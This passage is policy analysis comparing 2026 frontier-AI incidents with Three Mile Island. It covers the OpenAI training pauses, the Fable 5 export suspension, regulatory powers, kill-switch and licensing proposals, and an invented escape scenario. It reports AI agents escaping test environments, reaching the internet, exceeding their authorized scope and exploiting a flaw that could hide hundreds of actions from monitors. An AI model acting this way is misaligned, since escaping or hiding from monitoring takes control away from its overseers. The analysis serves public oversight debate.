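OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week stop for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Customers could still use the models already on the market.

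The Hugging Face breach was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and the company had never before paused development over safety. Unlike a utility in 1979, which could not change the rule that kept its reactor shut, OpenAI could rewrite its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was already doing so when it announced the pause.

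OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for smaller pauses. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as reactor licensing did.

The September pause was broader. After a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run and suspended nearly all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

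OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, and announced it on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents had no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest assurance because it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

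Outside reviewers had found weaknesses too. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

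The restart covered training and internal use, so it did not settle when OpenAI would release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Those results were reason enough to hold the model back, though the report came a few days after the Australian breach became public.

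Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's in September. Its August announcement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described halting outside hacking tests and suspending higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced a frontier model off the market in 2026, but before the July breach and for a different reason. In early June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most powerful model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. It did so under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

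The order did not mention US citizens, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

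The government was worried that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the warning came from a company that CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a clear and fair process.

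On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted US organizations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, but neither side explained what had changed technically. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

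This order was the closest the United States came to a government halt. It lasted 18 days and affected the use of two finished models, while the July breaches came from models in testing. The available law also strongly shaped the response. In 1979 the NRC could withhold a new license more easily than close a running reactor. In 2026 the Commerce Department could cut off foreign users' access to a running model with one letter, but developers needed no agency's approval to start a new training run.

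### What Washington asked for

Congress had passed no law in response by the end of November. After the July breach, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill to require a way of shutting models down, but it got too little support. The chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote on AI legislation until the following year, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The New York City Council was quicker to hold a hearing, where people from the AI companies and recently departed employees testified.

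An FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have caused it.

The White House accord committed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI.

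After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force made its strongest demand, that AI companies immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting eight days later. The October demand was therefore closer to a warning than a new rule, although a company that depends on the government's goodwill might well obey it.

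On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the definition excludes actions caused by an outside attacker who manipulates the agent.

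Under the voluntary practices, companies should limit what their agents can access, keep the ability to shut them down, preserve evidence and share details with the agencies. A company should start or resume training only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The company therefore decides whether to restart. The TechRadar article also objects that the practices do little for victims such as Hugging Face, because the practices are addressed to the companies running the agents.

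The agencies also want reports of near-misses. The neglected warning from Davis-Besse shows why these can matter. But a candid report may also show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what a company knew and when, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. By mid-November the Force was urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

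Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the aims of the Justice Department's task force as coordinating enforcement and protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

### What is binding

As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report an agent's escape. A California law passed before the incidents requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define such incidents narrowly, and no escape so far has clearly qualified.

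Prosecutors have a similar difficulty. The main federal law against hacking requires them to prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard when nobody told the agent to do it.

European law goes further on paper. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened its investigation. But the Act may not have required a report. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The European Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. According to Parekh, the Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model's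 release in Europe.

Australia has promised the most. Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it plans a new regulator. It is also considering making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" making incident reporting mandatory, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty and set no starting date. Albanese expects national standards, due by the end of 2026, to specify how companies must notify the government.

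OpenAI apologized to Australia but is unlikely to face a penalty. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Public opinion

Americans were uneasy about AI before the incidents. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, while 10 percent felt more excited than concerned. That spring, Gallup found that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

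In late September 2026, Parekh cited a recent *New York Times* poll in which 61 percent of likely voters opposed building the data centers that power AI. People can oppose a data center because of its effect on electricity bills or their neighborhood, so the poll is a poor measure of alarm about AI agents. Poll questions about AI also differ too much to show a change over time. In 1979, pollsters repeated a question from before the accident, so they could measure how far support for new nuclear plants had fallen.

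### Compared with 1979

| | Three Mile Island | OpenAI's pauses | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paused | NRC staff, later backed by the commissioners | OpenAI | Commerce ordered it for foreign users; Anthropic extended it to everyone |
| Who investigated | A presidential commission, the NRC and a group the NRC hired | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, with separate official inquiries | Commerce, working with Anthropic |
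| What they published | Detailed findings, recommendations and safety requirements | Reports on the Hugging Face breach and a summary of later security tests | Short statements, with no technical account of the solution |
| What ended the pause | The NRC set new requirements and licensed plants one by one | OpenAI judged its own repairs sufficient | Commerce lifted its order |

The investigators' powers differed most. The Kemeny Commission used its subpoena power to investigate managers and regulators as well as operators. METR could examine the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI allowed it to, and its August report dealt mainly with how the agents had behaved. Such an inquiry can explain an attack well but reveal little about why managers accepted the risk. Official inquiries could examine that question, but Australia published its review's recommendations without the findings behind them.

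OpenAI's pauses were also far shorter than the 17 months the NRC took to issue another full-power license. This is partly because a company can patch software in days, while a utility had to order equipment and retrain crews. But the NRC also had to agree on requirements for a whole industry and defend them against utilities and intervenors, while OpenAI had to satisfy only itself. OpenAI resumed training its models three weeks before it told the public.

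## What a more serious AI incident could trigger

The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed specialists and politicians but did not change most people's lives. A closer equivalent of Three Mile Island would be a visible failure at a leading developer that frightened many people and did expensive damage but killed few or none. TMI-2 cost about $1 billion to clean up, and the work lasted until 1993. The failure would also have to be the developer's own, because if a criminal had used a model to attack someone, many people would blame the criminal.

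The response to an AI incident would probably depend more on how much disruption it caused than on how technically serious it was. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favors halting work on more powerful AI, compares two cyberattacks. In 2015 attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals compromised the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped the flow, and drivers lined up for gasoline.

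### Whether the conditions of 1979 hold

| Condition | Reactors in 1979 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A license to withhold | Every new reactor needed one | No general US license to train or release a model |
| A regulator with technical staff | The NRC, with about 3,000 employees | Federal testers who cannot refuse a model; an EU office that can investigate |
| Opponents with a place in proceedings | Intervenors at licensing hearings | No hearing to join; a lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff |
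| A fixed site | The reactor | Data centers are fixed, but models can move between them |
| High costs while idle | Interest on a plant that earned nothing | Expensive chips, which can do other work |
| Weak demand | Yes | No |

The largest difference is that AI training does not require a license. In 1979 a new reactor could not operate without one, so government inaction kept new reactors shut. Because AI training continues unless someone stops it, a divided or understaffed government would produce no pause.

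Opponents have the most leverage at data centers. The NAACP, the civil rights group, sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it had built dozens of gas turbines to power a data center in Mississippi without the necessary air permits (Anderson, Frazier and colleagues, 2026, *Rational Security*). The Justice Department intervened to end the case, which it had never done before in a citizens' suit against a private company. Even a victory would have concerned only air pollution at one site, and a developer can run the same model elsewhere. Suffolk County had much more power over Shoreham because nobody could move the reactor.

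Idle equipment is expensive in both industries. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on chips it expects to replace after five years. The chips would lose about $2 billion in value each year, or $5.5 million a day. They would lose about $60 million during an 11-day pause and about $2.8 billion during a 17-month pause. But if only training were paused, the company could use the same chips to serve its existing customers and earn much of this back. Its position would resemble the Shoreham owner's only if an order stopped both training and use.

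Strong demand also makes a long pause less likely. A utility with surplus capacity in 1980 could delay or cancel a reactor without causing a power shortage. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that both sides wanted a quick settlement after Washington cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The government feared that a long ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry.

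In one respect, a pause would be easier to impose on AI than on nuclear power. Dozens of utilities were building reactors in 1979, but only a few companies train frontier models, so orders to three or four of them could stop most of that training in the United States.

### The powers available in late 2026

The speeds below are estimates, except for the export-control letter and the reporting deadlines.

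| Power | What it could stop | How fast | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter from the Commerce Department | Foreign access to a named model, and perhaps all access in practice | Hours | One company and its customers |
| Emergency economic powers | Some dealings with foreign countries and their nationals | Days | Companies with foreign customers |
| Federal purchasing | Use by agencies and some contractors | Days to months | One supplier |
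| EU AI Act | Availability of a model in the EU | Months | Developers that offer general-purpose models there |
| California law | No model directly; it requires reports and allows fines | Reports in 24 hours or 15 days | Large frontier developers |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, from 2027 | No model directly | Reports in 72 hours | Large frontier developers |
| Courts | Whatever conduct a judge names | Days for a temporary order, years for damages | The parties to a case |
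| Insurers | Coverage for losses | Usually at yearly renewal | Developers and business customers |

The export-control letter lets the government impose a license requirement overnight. Rozenshtein explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and shut off both models within hours.

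The legal basis for that order was weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet it restricted access for all foreign nationals. The rules also treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who queries a model never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the department lifted it a week later. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

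*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange for the government lifting the order, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. But other developers learned little about what they would have to do to avoid a similar order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that without broader safety rules, the department might have to keep issuing private, one-off orders.

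An export order would also be a poor response to an accident during training. It could cut off foreign customers while American employees continued the work that caused the accident. Rozenshtein points out that it could even exclude foreign researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

The president's emergency economic powers cover a wider range of foreign transactions, but the law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The government has more freedom over its own purchasing. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A company can lose government business through such a decision, but its other customers can keep using its models.

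The European Commission has the clearest power to take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that it sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. This process would be much slower than a letter from the Commerce Department, and it would not protect or restrict users in the United States.

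The inquiries into the 2026 breaches were still at an early stage in December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

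Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape from testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model got out and affected the EU market. That interpretation would cover many serious accidents, but the companies could contest it in court under the Act's research exemption.

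The state laws would produce information faster than restrictions. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for a repeated violation, but these are small amounts for a company of this size. Illinois's audits could show that a company had ignored its own safety plan, but an auditor cannot order the company to stop training.

A court could act within days if a plaintiff showed that serious harm was imminent, but that would be hard to show once the developer had shut down the agents involved. Lawsuits for damages could be larger but slower, and courts often reject claims from people who lost business without suffering injury or property damage.

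Federal law required reactor owners to carry accident coverage in 1979, and within days of the Three Mile Island accident, insurers were paying evacuees' living expenses. No federal law requires AI developers to carry similar insurance. An insurer could still demand better controls or exclude AI from a policy, although the largest developers might be able to cover their own losses. Hoefer thinks incident reports could help insurers learn which controls reduce risk.

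### An AI version of INPO

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that the leading AI companies should build their own version of INPO, the inspection body that nuclear utilities founded after Three Mile Island. He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows it well but may be inclined to favor it. He thinks AI companies, like the utilities, need to police one another to keep public confidence. He would start with a few large US companies and expand from there.

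Victor separates two jobs that people often call "regulation". The first is learning about new risks and sharing the findings, which he thinks industry experts do best. The second is imposing rules and penalties. He thinks Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company is a step toward the first job but isn't independent enough. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also argues that one AI company's mistake can hurt the others, and that the companies should regulate themselves before they lose credibility.

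The best reply is that the NRC backed INPO, and that this backing proved decisive at Peach Bottom. Victor largely accepts this. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he said almost all successful self-regulation happened because a government was ready to impose something worse, and called the lack of such a threat in Washington a huge risk. He thought fear of lawsuits might provide some of that pressure.

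Utilities also had less reason than AI companies to keep secrets from one another, because most were regional monopolies, while AI companies compete for the same customers and engineers. Victor doubts that AI companies would lend their best people to inspect rivals and suggests hiring independent engineers at good salaries.

INPO mainly checks how people run a machine whose design they already understand. Victor told KPBS that AI also carries the risk of inventing something dangerous, for which genetic engineering may be a better comparison. An AI version of INPO could therefore be better at preventing another badly isolated test, the kind that led to the July 2026 breaches, than at deciding whether a company should train a much more powerful model.

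The White House accord of September 2026 will be an early test. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to have their control teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Unlike INPO, the accord does not provide for inspections by rival companies. It may still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

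### Licenses and kill switches

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favoritism. Rozenshtein concluded from the Fable dispute that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress must provide real standards and a defined process.

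A licensing requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer, as it did on utilities in 1979. It would also give the government time to investigate after an accident without having to prove that each new model was dangerous.

Deciding what a developer must prove is difficult. Anthropic says that it, government testers and outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, but the government became concerned about a way around them within days of the launch. A licensing agency might well have approved the model. Supporters of licensing can answer that the NRC had also approved TMI-2, and that its power to order changes afterward was at least as useful as the original review.

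A license required only for public release would also not have covered testing, which is when the July breaches happened. An agency would have needed authority over training and testing to prevent them, as the NRC had over construction as well as operation. That authority would be much more intrusive, and large companies could afford the reviews more easily than small ones.

Some members of Congress want a narrower power to shut down AI models. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 had a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, argued that a person who did what OpenAI's agents had done would have committed a felony. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026)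 replied that such a switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. A switch could at least become a target for attackers, and turning off a model that hospitals or utilities relied on could also do harm. A switch would help stop an accident, but it would not determine when the model could run again.

### The warning about overregulation

Critics of AI regulation often cite nuclear power, but the nuclear record supports only part of their warning. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), blamed excessive caution for stopping the spread of reactors and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Changing requirements made unfinished plants more expensive, but reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island.

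The costs also depended heavily on when regulators imposed a requirement, as the late disputes over evacuation plans showed. This history is at least as good an argument for setting stable rules early as it is for having few rules.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes a middle position. It recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to respond later. Winter and Bullock think some measures can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Building up that ability would address a shortage of qualified staff like the one Denton faced in 1979. A skeptic could answer that experts without authority can't stop anything, and that the government would still have to improvise after an accident.

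Another argument against strict rules is that they would let China or another rival take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that abandoning safety rules would give any country a lasting lead, and argues that if every country abandons them, all become more vulnerable. Even if that is correct, each government may fear being the only one to slow down. Carter faced a milder version of this pressure when concern about imported oil led him to ask the NRC to resume licensing.

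### Whether an accident would produce useful rules

People who worry about catastrophic AI use the term "warning shot" for a smaller disaster that could persuade governments to act in time. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that such an event would have to happen early enough, be sudden and unexpected, and make a strong impression. People would also have to blame AI and turn against its further development, and someone would need a workable policy ready. The essay concludes that an event that meets these conditions and produces an adequate response may never happen.

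An AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure would make a strong impression but may not turn people against AI. Companies can argue that defenders need better models too, so a frightened government might buy more AI. The response to Three Mile Island also left nuclear power in use.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that people could stop at the last moment. It concludes that a visible disaster would almost certainly involve a much weaker system, and the resulting rules might not address the greater danger. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticizes safety advocates who count on a disaster to persuade others.

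The best reply is in *Warning shots*, which argues that less harmful events such as the Hugging Face breach, along with open letters from experts, can eventually be enough to prompt regulation. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating other technologies, but they have a reason not to wait if they come to believe that a single AI accident could kill everyone. This depends on persuading them that an accident could be that severe, which is the point in dispute.

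These writers also define success differently. Someone who wants fewer breaches would count better test security as progress, but someone who wants to stop the development of superintelligence would count it as a failure. The 1979 accident is encouraging only for people with the more modest aim. The most useful requirements that followed it addressed faults that investigators could identify, and people had advocated several of them before the accident.

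*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that an incident can make pauses and mandatory oversight politically possible, but that the response could be good or bad. It therefore recommends that people decide in advance how they would respond. That advice seems right for the first weeks, when officials have little time to design anything new and are likely to turn to an existing proposal.

Predictions about what an accident would do are mostly individual judgments. Victor thought in September that probably no AI escape so far had been serious enough to inspire real self-regulation. In IAPP's *AI risks are here*, Gill Whitehead of Oxford predicted that "more incidents will lead to more regulation", but she was discussing harm to children, which may provoke a stronger reaction than damage to computers. In its 2025 survey, Gallup measured support for AI safety rules before any such accident and did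 not ask people how they would respond to one.

### A hypothetical accident

The following case is invented. In March 2027, agents in a training run at a leading American developer escape their test environment. While looking for more computing power, they break into a company whose software schedules fuel deliveries and corrupt its records. Pipeline operators in the United States and a fuel terminal in the Netherlands shut down for eight days because they cannot trust the data. Gas stations in six states run dry. The losses reach $3 billion, but investigators confirm no deaths. The developer realizes on the second day that its agents are responsible.

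Every response in the table is an inference.

| Time | Inferred response | Reason for the inference |
|---|---|---|
| First week | The developer stops the run and pauses other training of its most capable models | OpenAI did this in September 2026 |
| First week | Most rivals keep training | The pauses of 2026 mainly followed companies' own incidents or test results |
| First week | Federal officials demand the developer's records | The Super Intelligence Force demanded disclosure in October 2026 |
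| First week | Commerce restricts a released model only if it appears to share the fault | The Fable order concerned models already in use |
| By six months | The developer resumes training after one to three months | It can repair software quickly, but officials and victims want outside checks |
| By six months | Congress holds hearings but rejects a general pause | It did so in 1979, and demand for AI is stronger |
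| By six months | The European Commission opens formal proceedings | The accident disrupted a business in the EU |
| By six months | Fuel companies and their customers sue | The losses are large and the developer has money |
| By three years | Incident reports and outside tests become mandatory for the largest developers | Proposals and state laws already exist |
| By three years | Some local governments delay data centers | Opponents can use the accident in permit disputes |
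| By three years | Companies train more capable models under tighter security | Customers still want them |

Events in the first week would depend heavily on whether the developer could show that every agent had stopped. If it could not, officials might face days of uncertainty like those over the hydrogen in the TMI-2 reactor. They might then ask all frontier developers to pause, and the companies would find it hard to refuse publicly. Such a request could take effect faster than any law, but the pause would last only as long as the companies cooperated.

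The reporting laws might not establish even the basic facts. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Much of the $3 billion would be lost business rather than property damage, so the developer's lawyers could argue that the incident did not meet the threshold. TMI-2 would probably have met it on property damage alone.

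The estimate of one to three months is the least certain part of the case. Denton's estimate for Salem 2 proved far too short because the NRC kept finding more to do, and an AI investigation could also uncover new flaws. But the government would have no license to withhold, so it would have trouble making the developer wait for the results, and pressure from customers and investors would grow each month.

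The three-year predictions depend partly on who controls Congress and the White House after the 2028 election. If Congress did nothing, the Federal Trade Commission could still negotiate an order with the developer. Such orders often last 20 years, but it would bind only that company. Rules for the whole industry would then have to come from the states, the EU or the companies themselves.

### Facts that would change the result

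The same amount of damage could lead to very different outcomes. These links are also inferences.

| What people learn | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The developer finds one specific flaw, repairs it, and outsiders confirm the repair | Short pause |
| Other developers show that they do not have the flaw | Short pause at one company |
| The same failure could happen at several developers | Lasting requirements |
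| Managers ignored written warnings from their staff | Lasting requirements |
| A released model has the fault, and customers depend on it | Longer restrictions, with exceptions for essential services |
| A foreign government or criminal directed the agents | No binding change for developers, and more spending on defense |
| Investigators blame the victim's poor security | No binding change |
| The developer keeps the evidence private | No binding change, unless a court or Congress obtains it |

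Evidence that an AI company had ignored a warning, as the Davis-Besse warning was ignored before Three Mile Island, would probably matter most. It would make the accident harder to call unforeseeable and would help both plaintiffs and legislators. Investigators would probably need subpoenas to find such a document.

A second accident could matter more than the severity of the first. After one accident, a developer can say that it has fixed the fault. If a similar accident happened at a rival six months later, that answer would no longer be enough, and companies that had opposed common rules might start asking for them in order to keep their customers' confidence.
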